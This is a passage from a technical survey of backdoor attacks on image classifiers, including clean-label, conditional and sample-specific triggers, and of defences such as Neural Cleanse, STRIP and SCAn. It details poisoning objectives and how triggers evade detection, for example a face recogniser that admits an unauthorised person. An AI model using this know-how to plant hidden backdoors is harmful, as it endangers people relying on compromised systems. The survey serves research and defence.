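Clean-label attacks need well-designed triggers because the network can classify a picture of a bird labeled "bird" without learning the trigger. On CIFAR-10, ordinary triggers succeeded on more than 90% of images only when the attacker altered about 70% of the pictures in the target class. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, a drop that a user could notice by comparing classes.

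Besides images of the target class, the Narcissus attacker needs public images related to the victim's task, but these can show completely different classes. For example, someone attacking a face recogniser may not know whom it will recognise, but can download photographs of other people. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the public images and then briefly fine-tunes it on the target-class images.

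The attacker then searches for the pattern δ that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t)

where f is the surrogate, t is the target class, ℓ is the classification loss and the sum runs over the target-class images x. A limit on the change to each pixel keeps the pattern faint. Neural Cleanse minimises a similar loss over pictures of other classes, whereas Narcissus starts from pictures already in the target class and makes the surrogate more confident about them. The resulting pattern contains features typical of that class, so a network trained on a few pictures with the pattern readily associates the two.

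The table shows the main results. The last column gives the best result for other clean-label attacks whose trigger works on all source classes.

| Victim's dataset | Public data for the surrogate | Altered images | Success of Narcissus | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 25 (0.05%) | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| PubFig (faces) | CelebA | 3 (0.024%) | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 50 (0.05%) | 85.8% | 1.7% |

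As in Qi's attacks, the attacker used a stronger version of the trigger on test images than on training images. Narcissus also compared well with attacks that change labels. With the same number of altered images, a BadNets patch on relabelled images succeeded on 88.1% of CIFAR-10 images but almost none in the other two datasets.

Most of the benefit came from the public data. With a surrogate trained on Tiny ImageNet and not adjusted to the target class, the attack still succeeded on 85.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Adjusting the surrogate raised this to 97.4%, but adjusting it too much made the trigger less effective, perhaps because the surrogate had already learned the few target-class images too well.

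The surrogate also didn't need the same architecture as the victim's network. Across nine surrogate-victim pairings of three architectures on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. GoogLeNet was the best surrogate for every victim network. It was also the most accurate of the three on the ordinary task, so a surrogate's accuracy may matter more than its similarity to the victim's network.

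### How Narcissus avoids detection

Narcissus has a single target class and works on inputs of any class, yet Neural Cleanse flagged no class in a CIFAR-10 model with this backdoor. According to the paper, the trigger is hard to reconstruct because it covers the whole image. The patterns that Neural Cleanse found for the other classes also covered the whole image, so the target class didn't stand out.

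Anti-Backdoor Learning failed for a different reason. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only three of the 500 low-loss images it set aside for unlearning came from the target class, and none of the three contained the trigger. After unlearning, the attack still succeeded on 98.5% of images.

Another defence, I-BAU, alternates between reconstructing triggers and making the network unlearn them. It weakened the attack, but its results were unstable, and accuracy on clean inputs fell as it began to remove recognisable features of real objects. The researchers conclude that the trigger is as persistent as the target class's own features, so removing it also harms ordinary classification.

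A much simpler detector, which looks for fine, rapidly changing detail, found every image with the original trigger. The faint pattern contains a lot of this detail, which is less common in natural pictures. When the researchers restricted their search for a trigger to smoother patterns, the detection rate fell to 59%. But the smoother trigger needed a poisoning rate of 0.8%, sixteen times the original rate, to succeed on 90.3% of images. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 93.2% compared with 95.6% for a clean model.

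The surrogate lets the attacker alter very few images and keep their labels correct. Unlike cover samples, it doesn't weaken the association between the trigger and the target class. Detectors fail mostly because of the trigger's shape and the small number of poisoned samples.

### Keeping an altered model accurate

Some attackers start from a trained model instead of supplying training data. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who downloads a face-recognition model, alters it and uploads it again. In the paper's example, an access-control system built on the altered model identifies Alice, who isn't allowed to enter, as Candy, who is.

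The attack is called trigger-free because the attacker trains the model to classify Alice's own face as Candy, without her wearing a sticker or glasses. Under the broader definition, in which a trigger can be any feature that activates a backdoor, Alice's face is the trigger, but the attacker adds nothing to the picture.

The attacker has Alice's photographs but not the original training data. Training the model only to label these photographs "Candy" would soon make it label everyone "Candy", because no other examples would preserve its ability to recognise other people. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

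To limit it, Wang and colleagues keep a copy of the original model and add three penalties to the attack's loss:

ℓ(attack) + α · ℓ(outputs) + β · ℓ(heatmaps) + ℓ(weights)

The attack term is small when the altered model labels Alice's photographs "Candy". The output term penalises differences between the class probabilities of the original and altered models, a method called knowledge distillation. The heatmap term penalises differences between their Grad-CAM heatmaps. The last term discourages changes to weights that seem important to the original task. The constants α and β scale the output and heatmap terms.

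In the basic version, the attacker calculates all four terms from Alice's photographs. The attack term and the output term then conflict, because one trains the model to change its prediction for each photograph and the other trains it to keep the old one. In the experiments, giving the output term too much weight greatly reduced attack success.

An auxiliary dataset removes much of this conflict. The attacker still uses Alice's photographs for the attack term but calculates the output and heatmap terms from other pictures. The model can then learn a new answer for Alice while keeping its old answers for everyone else.

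Auxiliary images raised both attack success and clean accuracy on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, but made little difference on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how similar the auxiliary images were to the training data. Faces resemble one another, so other face pictures share many features with the training data. The classes in CIFAR-100 vary more, and the auxiliary images were less like the training images.

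That explanation is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to establish it. The two models also differed in network design and in the number of classes, with 20 people for FaceScrub and 80 classes for CIFAR-100. The auxiliary face pictures came from FaceScrub too, although none of them appeared in the training data. An attacker who collected faces from the internet might have a poorer match and gain less.

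If no suitable data exist, the attacker can generate substitutes with model inversion, which adjusts an arbitrary image until the original model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The generated images usually didn't look much like the training images, but using them for the output and heatmap terms still improved the attack on FaceScrub.

Wang and colleagues argue that the attack bypasses trigger-based detectors, but they report no test against any detector. The argument seems reasonable for SentiNet. If SentiNet cut out Alice's face and pasted it onto other pictures, the model might label them "Candy", but a photograph of the real Candy could produce the same result. The argument is less clear for Neural Cleanse, because enlarging the class for Candy might also let a small pattern move other people into it. The attack is narrower than an ordinary backdoor, since it works only for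 the person whose photographs the attacker used.

### The defender's data problem

Someone trying to remove a backdoor has almost the same problem as the attacker in the Alice example. They also have to change one behaviour of a finished model without damaging the rest, and they usually don't have the original training data. Most repair methods assume the user has a small set of suitable clean images.

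Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested what happens when those images are less suitable. They compared seven repair methods on seven attacks, including BadNets, WaNet and a blended picture. Each repair set was 5% of the size of the original training set. The images came from five sources:

- clean images that the model had seen during training
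- images from the same dataset that the researchers had held back
- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from generative models
- for CIFAR-10, similar pictures from ImageNet

Images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best, but they didn't always remove the backdoor. Ordinary retraining on them worked poorly against the blended-picture trigger, while retraining on unfamiliar images worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values. This can also reduce the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

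This was clear in the tests on BadNets and CIFAR-10. The table compares clean accuracy after repair with held-back images and after repair with ImageNet images. The last column shows the effect of Guided Input Calibration, a correction that Wei and colleagues propose.

| Repair method | Held-back images | ImageNet pictures | ImageNet pictures with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
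| NPD | 87.9% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.7% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| FST | 86.5% | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 79.9% | 84.0% |

Attack success after repair was below 2% in every case in the table, so using images from another source mainly reduced accuracy. ANP and NPD, which make limited changes to the network, reduced it by 6.3 and 3.5 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by 12.3. Synthetic images reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, repairing a BadNets model with synthetic images and FT-SAM left clean accuracy at only 15.4%, which few users would accept.

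Before the repair, Guided Input Calibration slightly adjusts each auxiliary image to increase the backdoored model's confidence in the correct label. This brings the image's features closer to those of the original training data. On Tiny ImageNet, calibration raised clean accuracy in the BadNets test from 15.4% to 39.6%, which is still poor.

Adjusting the images with a backdoored model risks adding something like the trigger to those of the target class, since that would also make the model more confident. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change and report that the adjusted images showed no signs of poisoning. Calibration did raise attack success in some tests, but by less than one percentage point for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

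The study's attacks had one target class by default, so its results don't show how well these repair methods would remove an all-to-X backdoor with imperfect data. The study also didn't measure detection, which imperfect data may affect too. STRIP sets its threshold from the scores of clean images, so if those images differ from the ones the model receives in use, it may reject more legitimate inputs than intended or accept more triggered ones.

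## What happens when the trigger works on only some inputs?

An attacker can weaken a trigger without adding target classes. In a conditional backdoor, the trigger leads to a single target class, but only on inputs that meet a condition the attacker has chosen. The model should ignore the trigger on all other inputs. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, y is its true class and t is the target class, the attacker wants

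f(T(x)) = t if x meets the condition, and f(T(x)) = y if it doesn't

The trigger can be made to work only on images of a certain class, images with a feature that occurs in many classes, such as a smile, or images in a hidden subgroup of one class. Papers on these attacks measure attack success only on the images where the trigger is meant to work. They also report how often it works on other images, a rate the attacker wants to keep as low as possible.

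### One source class

Relabelling only stop signs, as the attacker did in BadNets, doesn't confine a trigger to stop signs. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) put a trigger on 200 GTSRB images from one class, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trigger then worked on 99.6% of images from that class, but also on 54.6% of images across all classes. When they pasted it onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network gave the target label 98.7% of the time. The network had largely learned the simple rule that the trigger means the target class, because nothing in the training data contradicted that rule.

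The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To fit these, the network has to recognise the source class before it responds to the trigger. With 2% of the training set mislabelled and cover samples making up another 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% cover samples, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 96%, the same as for a clean model.

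The attacker only has to supply data, but the trigger is much less useful as a general tool. If someone put it on equal numbers of signs from all 43 classes, it would succeed about 7% of the time. This limitation matters little to an attacker with one purpose, such as the dishonest system administrator in the paper's example, who wants a face recogniser to identify him as the chief executive.

### Why the usual detectors miss TaCT

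Neural Cleanse misses TaCT, as it misses all-to-all attacks, because no small pattern moves every other class to the target. Tang and colleagues ran the original code on 1,376 GTSRB models, using every class as the target in turn. It flagged the target class, with an anomaly index above 2, in only 89 models (6.5%). It also flagged 5.4% of the non-target classes, so a flag was little help in identifying the target.

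The run-time detectors also fail much as they do with an all-to-all attack. STRIP blends the input with other images, which obscures the source class. When SentiNet pastes the suspected trigger onto other images, few of them change to the target class.

Tang and colleagues gave both run-time detectors some help. Their version of STRIP blended the suspect image only with images from the source class, although a real user wouldn't know which class that was. In the GTSRB test, they gave SentiNet the exact trigger region, so it didn't have to find the trigger with a heatmap. The table shows the share of clean images (or clean classes, for Neural Cleanse) that each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacks.

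| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary backdoor | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP with source-class images | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

All three detectors worked reasonably well on the ordinary backdoors, so the condition is the likely cause of the failure.

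STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so about one in ten of the randomly chosen images shows the source class, compared with one in 43 on GTSRB. Even so, catching 99% of TaCT images on CIFAR-10 would have meant rejecting 71.8% of clean images.

The attacker can also choose several source classes, which makes the trigger more useful but easier to find. In another test by Tang and colleagues, the reconstructed trigger shrank as the real one worked on more images, and its norm became unusually small once the real trigger worked on about half of all images. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (2023) reports the same pattern in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class or reconstruct the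 trigger when there were three source classes, and detection became harder as the number of source classes fell.

Newer detectors often still assume that a trigger works on inputs from every class, which is not true of TaCT. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* notes that several otherwise different methods maximise the average probability of a candidate class over clean images from the other classes. A trigger that works on only one of those classes can raise that average only slightly.

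### Looking for two groups in one class

Source-specific backdoors also cause problems for defences that look for a separate cluster of triggered images in the training data. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes the latent representations of triggered and clean images under such a backdoor as deeply tangled. Activation Clustering, which tries to split each class into two clusters, had a false-alarm rate of 77.5% on GTSRB when set to catch 95% of TaCT's target classes.

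Tang and colleagues designed the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn) for this case. It assumes that the representation r of an image from class t has two parts:

r = μₜ + ε

The vector μₜ describes what images of the class have in common, such as one person's facial features. The vector ε describes how a particular image varies, for example in lighting, pose or expression. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class and estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images.

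A poisoned target class contains two kinds of image, such as real pictures of the chief executive and mislabelled pictures of the administrator. These should have two different centres, μ₁ and μ₂. SCAn therefore divides each class into the two groups that best fit this description and calculates

J = Σ [d²(r, μₜ) − d²(r, μⱼ)]

where d is distance measured relative to the usual variation, μₜ is the centre of the whole class and μⱼ is the centre of the image's own group. J is large when two centres describe the class much better than one.

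Consider an invented one-dimensional example in which a class has 90 images at 0 and 10 at 4, with the usual variation set to 1. The single centre is at 0.4. Each of the 90 images adds 0.16 to J and each of the other 10 adds 12.96, so J is 144. If all 100 images were at the same point, J would be 0. Real classes always have some spread, so SCAn compares J across all classes using a median-based index like that of Neural Cleanse. It flags classes with an index above e², or about 7.4.

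SCAn discounts differences in directions where images of every class vary, so it can find groups that ordinary clustering misses. In offline tests on the same TaCT attacks, it detected 95% of target classes, with false-alarm rates of 0.15% on GTSRB and 0% on CIFAR-10. Clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough, and the method still worked when up to 17% of these supposedly clean images were poisoned.

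SCAn needs examples of triggered images, so someone who controls the training data can use it, but someone who has only downloaded a model can't. The researchers also ran SCAn on incoming images, where its false-alarm rates stayed below 0.5% at the same detection level. They estimate that it has to receive about 50 attack images before it becomes reliable, though an intruder may need just one.

An attacker can also hide the unusual classes by using many triggers with different targets. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn missed some target classes once there were eight or more triggers. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half the classes were targets. Beyond that point, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and attack success fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

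Tang and colleagues tried to evade SCAn by repeatedly adjusting the trigger, retraining the model and measuring SCAn's index. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics cards, the index had not fallen meaningfully. But that attack changed only the trigger. In 2022, Qi and colleagues evaded SCAn using partial triggers and cover samples.

### Searching pairs of classes

A user who has only the model can search each pair of source and target classes, as the Neural Cleanse paper suggested. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) builds a detector on this idea. For every pair (s, t), the detector looks for the smallest change that moves most images of class s to class t. An unusually small change reveals the backdoor and its source and target classes. The detector is designed for faint triggers that people can't see.

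The number of pairs can make this impractical. The MegaFace model that Tang and colleagues used has 647,608 classes and about 419 billion pairs. They argue that the faster divide-and-conquer search proposed for Neural Cleanse wouldn't help, because it relies on the ordinary search to narrow the candidates, and that search found only 6.5% of the target classes.

Searching pairs works against TaCT because the trigger affects nearly all images of the source class. An attacker can remove this property too, by making the trigger depend on a condition that only some images in each class meet.

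### A smile, glasses or rain

The horizontal class backdoor, introduced in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, works on images from any class if they contain both the trigger and an "innocuous feature", one irrelevant to the model's ordinary task. For example, a face recogniser might identify anyone as the administrator if they smile while wearing a certain sticker. It would still identify people correctly if they only smiled or only wore the sticker.

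The attacker mislabels triggered pictures of smiling people and adds cover samples of people who carry the trigger but don't smile. The network then has to detect smiles, which a good face recogniser should ignore, and respond only when a smile and the trigger appear together.

An attacker who controls training can write these requirements into the loss:

ℓ(clean images, y) + α · ℓ(triggered images without the feature, y) + β · ℓ(triggered images with the feature, t)

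The constants α and β balance the terms. If β is too large, either the trigger or the feature alone may activate the backdoor.

The researchers used a plain white square as the trigger on three datasets. For MNIST, the feature was a white digit on black paper, and for GTSRB it was simulated rain. For face recognition, they used pictures of 200 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

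| Dataset and feature | Attacker supplies data: success | Attacker supplies data: works without the feature | Attacker trains the model: success | Attacker trains the model: works without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black paper | 99.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, rain | 98.9% | 1.1% | 99.2% | 0.6% |
| CelebA, smile | 92.6% | 9.6% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth | 93.8% | 8.2% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
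| CelebA, glasses | 98.4% | 5.6% | 97.9% | 1.2% |

The model assigned inputs with the feature but no trigger to the target class in at most 7.5% of cases. When the feature was a smile, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points if the attacker only supplied data and by 1.4 points if the attacker trained the model. In the other cases it fell by less than one point or not at all.

When the attacker only supplied data, these attacks used poisoning rates of 12% to 15%, which is high for an attacker trying to avoid notice. On GTSRB, a poisoning rate of 4% still gave a success rate of up to 92%. At 1%, success fell to 72.4%, and the trigger worked on 21.5% of images without rain, because there were too few examples to teach the network either to respond to the trigger in rain or to ignore it otherwise.

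The attack is also weaker when the feature is hard to see. In a test on a model that classifies skin lesions, the researchers designed the trigger to work only on images of patients under 55. It worked on 75.9% of these images and 16.3% of the others. Training the network to predict age as well raised the first figure to 90.8% and lowered the second to 7.6%.

A trigger that works only on inputs with a certain feature limits attackers less if they can produce that feature themselves. Most people can smile at will, for example, but an attacker can't make it rain on a particular road sign. If 40% of the pictures in a dataset show smiles, the success rates for the data-only smile attack imply that a trigger placed on every picture would work on about 43% of them, compared with the published success rate of 92.6%.

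### Eleven defences against the horizontal class backdoor

Neural Cleanse requires its pattern to work on more than 99% of images, which rules out a trigger that works only on smiling faces. Searching pairs of classes doesn't solve this, because each source class still contains both smiling and unsmiling faces. STRIP can also miss such a trigger, because blending can hide the smile while leaving the trigger visible, and the network then no longer predicts the target class with confidence.

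The researchers tested these two detectors and nine other defences, mostly on GTSRB and CelebA. Ranges in the table cover different datasets and both kinds of attacker.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small trigger | Missed all 20 models, with average indices of 1.55 to 1.72 |
| STRIP | Blends images and measures entropy | At a 5% false rejection rate, missed 99.5% to 100% of triggered images on GTSRB and 63% to 67% on CelebA |
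| ABS | Looks for single neurons that can produce the target class | Failed on GTSRB and CelebA |
| MNTD | Trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models | Wrong on about half of all models |
| MM-BD | Looks for a class to which the model can give an unusually large score margin | Detected 7 of 10 models, then 0 of 10 after the attack was changed |
| SCAn | Looks for two groups in a class | Missed 62% to 90% of poisoned datasets |
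| Beatrix | Looks for unusual relationships between a network's features | Missed 71% to 100% in five of six tests |
| Februus | Cuts out and repaints the suspect region | Attack success remained at 85% to 99.8% |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean images | Clean accuracy fell before attack success did |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | Attack success remained above 99% with the usual amount of clean data |
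| MOTH | Retrains the model to make each class harder to reach from the others | Attack success remained at 49% to 97% in five of six tests |

In the sixth MOTH test, attack success fell to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 47.4%, too low for the model to be useful. Beatrix's exception was CelebA, where it missed no poisoned classes. The researchers discount this result because Beatrix needs at least eight clean images per class and they had only five, and because its decisions were unreliable.

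SCAn and Beatrix were designed with source-specific backdoors in mind, so their failures are the most informative. SCAn treats smiles as normal variation that occurs in every class, so it discounts the feature the attack depends on. The mislabelled images also come from many classes and share no dominant trigger, so they probably don't form a single second group.

The paper concludes that none of the defences is robust, but the evidence varies in strength. The researchers ran each detector's published code, usually on five models per setting. They ran Neural Cleanse 20 times per model, on five models for each of two datasets and two kinds of attacker. They didn't adapt it to the attack, for instance by searching only pictures of smiling people. A defender who guessed the right feature might recover the trigger that way, though there are many features to try.

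MNTD's result is weak evidence about this attack. The researchers themselves attribute the result mainly to MNTD's sensitivity to training settings, which would also affect its results on ordinary backdoors.

MM-BD detected all but three of the models trained with the unmodified attack. Those three had lower attack success than the others, at about 92%, so the researchers trained ten new models with attack success limited to around 90%, and MM-BD missed all ten. An attacker can therefore evade MM-BD by accepting a less reliable trigger.

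The Neural Cleanse tests lack a comparison with ordinary backdoors in the same networks. This matters because some of the same researchers had found, in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, that Neural Cleanse often failed on ordinary patch triggers in large networks. The Beatrix tests did include such a comparison. On MNIST, Beatrix detected a "composite" backdoor, which is triggered when an image contains features from two classes, and caught 87.3% of triggered images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

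### A hidden subgroup

*LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) divides a source class into subgroups that only the attacker knows and gives each subgroup its own trigger. A class of cats might have four subgroups, each with a different coloured patch as its trigger. The first patch makes the model classify cats in the first subgroup as the target class but does not affect other cats. LOTUS assumes that the attacker trains the model.

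The subgroups can be based on visible differences, such as species of bird. More often, the attacker groups the images by their features in an existing network and trains a surrogate model to tell the groups apart. People usually can't see what distinguishes the resulting groups.

The victim's network must recognise the class and the subgroup, then check whether the trigger matches. Mislabelled images alone don't teach it to do this. When Cheng and colleagues tested four triggers on CIFAR-10 with only those images, each trigger worked on nearly every image of the source class, whatever its subgroup. They next added images with the wrong trigger and the correct label, then images with both the right trigger and a wrong one, also correctly labelled.

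| Training images with correct labels | Success of the matching trigger | Success of a wrong trigger | Success of several triggers together | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triggered images | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 5.34 |
| Images with a wrong trigger | 94.2% | 19.0% | 73.9% | 2.16 |
| Images with a wrong trigger, and with the right and a wrong one | 91.4% | 14.2% | 0.02% | 1.16 |

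In the second row, several patches together still work on most images, so they form a nearly universal trigger that a search can find. In the third row, this is no longer possible and the index falls below 2, but the attack's success rate also drops by about seven percentage points.

Across four datasets and seven network designs, the matching trigger succeeded on 89.0% to 96.5% of source-class images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. Wrong triggers and combinations succeeded 1.8% to 6.9% of the time on average. The triggers leaked more to other classes, where the trigger for the appropriate subgroup worked on 11% to 20% of images.

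Cheng and colleagues tested four methods that reconstruct triggers, including Neural Cleanse and the improved search by Tao and colleagues. They gave each method 100 clean images from the source class, information a real defender would not have. All four missed LOTUS. With the same information, Neural Cleanse, Tao's method and ABS did detect several other attacks limited to one source class, including BadNets. Limiting an attack to one source class therefore offers little protection once the defender searches that class separately. LOTUS evades this search because each of its triggers works on only about a quarter of the images in that class.

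In a test where the defender knew the subgroups, Neural Cleanse gave indices of 2.59, 1.99, 2.37 and 2.84, so three of the four searches exposed the backdoor. When the defender had to guess the subgroups by clustering the images or their internal features, every index was below 1.4. At best, 67% of a guessed subgroup matched a real one. The small triggers are still in the model, and the attack depends on the defender not knowing which images to use in the search.

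These tests cover fewer models than the TaCT tests. The search for subgroups used one CIFAR-10 model. Another test used six models to evaluate two classifiers that recognise backdoored models. MNTD caught three of the six, and the other classifier caught one. For STRIP, Cheng and colleagues report that the entropy scores of 400 clean and 400 triggered images overlapped on both CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, but they give no error rates.

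LOTUS was also harder to remove than most of the attacks it was compared with. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data left its success rate at 46.9%, compared with 1.7% for BadNets. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left LOTUS at 34.9%, slightly below LIRA (37.9%) and DFST (36.2%), so the paper's claim that LOTUS outlasted every other attack isn't true for that defense.

This also makes the attack more complicated, because the attacker has to run each image through the surrogate model to find its subgroup before choosing a trigger. That is easy with a digital file but harder with a sticker on a real object, since a new camera angle might put the picture in a different subgroup.

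A simpler version uses whole classes as subgroups. Cheng and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, each with its own trigger and all with the same target class. When images carried the trigger for their pair, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time, and Neural Cleanse gave the model an anomaly index of 1.61. The attack works on images from every class, and the attacker only needs to know what an image shows to choose the right trigger.

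## How can a trigger escape reconstruction or localisation?

A trigger can be hard to find even if it works on every input and always leads to the same target class. Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed pattern, and SentiNet looks for a region it can cut out, so a trigger that varies between inputs and isn't confined to such a region can escape both. An attacker can also keep an ordinary patch but teach the model to respond only to a nearly exact copy, so that inexact patterns give a search little guidance. An attacker who trains the model can also add a training penalty on whatever the detector measures.

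### Bending the whole image

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. The attacker chooses a warping field M once and uses it for every picture. The triggered image is

T(x) = W(x, M)

where M tells each pixel which nearby point to take its new colour from, and W carries this out. M changes smoothly across the image, so shapes bend a little, but the attacker adds nothing to the picture. In a test with human viewers, people misjudged 28.0% of a mix of clean and warped images. For four earlier attacks, the figure was between 2.6% and 7.7%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the warp was hard to see but not invisible.

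Neural Cleanse can't describe a warping trigger with a mask and a pattern, because these always push a given pixel towards the same colour. Suppose the warp moves everything near a certain pixel one place to the right. In a photograph where that pixel shows bright sky just to the right of a dark wall, its brightness falls from 0.9 to 0.2. In another, where the bright side is on the left, it rises from 0.2 to 0.9. In a third, the pixel is in the middle of a plain wall and doesn't change. No single mask and pattern can reproduce all three results.

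SentiNet has a different problem, because the warp affects the entire picture and leaves no separate object for a heatmap to outline. If SentiNet cut out a region anyway and pasted it onto another photograph, most of that photograph would remain unwarped.

But the network may learn something simpler than the warp. When Nguyen and Tran trained models in the usual way, the attack worked, but the models had learned small pixel-level traces left by warping, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored models. The researchers therefore added cover samples, which are correctly labelled images with a randomly altered warp. These teach the network to ignore every warp except M.

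The resulting CIFAR-10 model assigned 99.6% of images with the chosen warp to the target class. It classified 93.6% of images with an altered warp correctly, compared with 94.2% of clean images. Attack success was at least 98.8% on all four datasets.

Even this training may not remove every simple substitute for the warp, because Tao and colleagues, using their improved search, found small patterns with a similar effect in all four published WaNet models. A model may therefore still respond to a pattern that a mask can describe, even when no mask can describe its actual trigger.

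WaNet is fairly robust. When Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images on a screen under poor conditions, the attack still worked nearly 100% of the time. Its main drawback for the attacker is that the published attack requires control over training. It also mislabels about 10% of the training images and uses another 20% as cover samples, which would be a lot for someone who only contributes data.

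### Rotating or shifting it

*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses an even simpler change as its trigger, either a rotation by a particular angle or a sideways shift by a particular distance. For the rotation trigger, the attacker rotates some training images by the chosen angle and gives them the target label. The rest get random smaller rotations and keep their correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to the chosen angle and not to rotation in general.

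The table compares the two versions with WaNet. All three attacks mislabelled 5% of the training images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | GTSRB, success | GTSRB, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 92.3% | – | 97.5% |
| WaNet | 96.8% | 91.0% | 67.7% | 97.0% |
| BATT, rotation | 99.7% | 90.4% | 99.97% | 97.3% |
| BATT, shift | 99.7% | 91.7% | 99.9% | 96.8% |

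Xu and colleagues describe BATT as an attack that alters only data and doesn't require control over the training procedure. But the 5% poisoning rate counts only mislabelled images. The attacker also rotates or shifts all the others, so they must supply or edit the whole training set. Someone who can only post a few hundred poisoned pictures online couldn't carry out the attack as published.

Neural Cleanse reconstructed a recognisable white patch for a BadNets model but only meaningless patterns for BATT. Grad-CAM, which SentiNet uses to locate a trigger, highlighted the BadNets patch but no comparable region for BATT. These results are example images, and Xu and colleagues report no anomaly indices or error rates. The examples therefore show that the two methods failed to recover the trigger, but not how often they would fail to detect the attack.

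On GTSRB, the repair method NAD, which retrains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy, reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.2% but left both versions of BATT at 99.99%. MCR, a repair method that looks for a better model on a path between two sets of weights, reduced the rate to 0.1% for BadNets and to between 62% and 64% for BATT.

A rotation is easy to use on real objects. When the researchers photographed traffic signs with a phone, the model gave the target label to every sign at the chosen angle and the correct label to signs at the other angles. But the attacker can't prevent someone else from producing the same trigger. Angles close to the chosen one also activated the backdoor fairly often, so a badly mounted camera could reveal it.

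### A different trigger for every image

Instead of choosing one transformation, an attacker can give each image its own pattern. *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* describes such a trigger as a function of the input, and Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, introduced a version in which a neural network g generates it. If B(x, p) is the image x with pattern p added, the attack has two aims:

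f(B(x, g(x))) = t, and f(B(x, g(x′))) = y

where y is the true class of x and x′ is any other image. An image's own pattern should lead to the target class t, while a pattern made for another image should have no effect.

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. Some training images carry their own pattern and the target label, and others carry a borrowed pattern and their correct label. The training loss also includes

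‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

which is large when two different images receive similar patterns. Without this term, the generator soon produces the same pattern for everything, and the attack becomes an ordinary one.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each image's own trigger pattern activated the backdoor at least 99.3% of the time. When an image carried a pattern made for another image, the models classified it correctly 95.3%, 88.2% and 96.8% of the time, respectively. The CIFAR-10 figure is 6.5 percentage points below the accuracy on clean images.

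Nguyen and Tran's attack is still all-to-one, because the attacker can send any image to the target class. But no single pattern works on every image, and Neural Cleanse gave all three models an anomaly index below its detection threshold of 2. SentiNet's paste test should fail too, because the network has learned to ignore a pattern pasted onto a different picture. Nguyen and Tran report that the attack also evaded STRIP, which changes the picture that the pattern has to match.

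This is difficult for the attacker, who must control training and needs a separate generator for each backdoored model. The attacker also has to know the image before computing its trigger. That is possible with a digital file, but a sticker printed in advance may not match the picture a camera takes later.

*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that removes the need to control training. The attack marks features of the image, such as edges or corners, then uses a separate network to remove the visible marks. This leaves faint traces that people can't see but a classifier can learn. Because the marks depend on the image's contents, every image gets a different trigger.

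With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images in a 200-class subset of ImageNet and in the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M. With 1% poisoned, it still succeeded on about 94% to 95% of the ImageNet images and more than 99% of the faces. A trigger moved to a different image worked less than 2% of the time.

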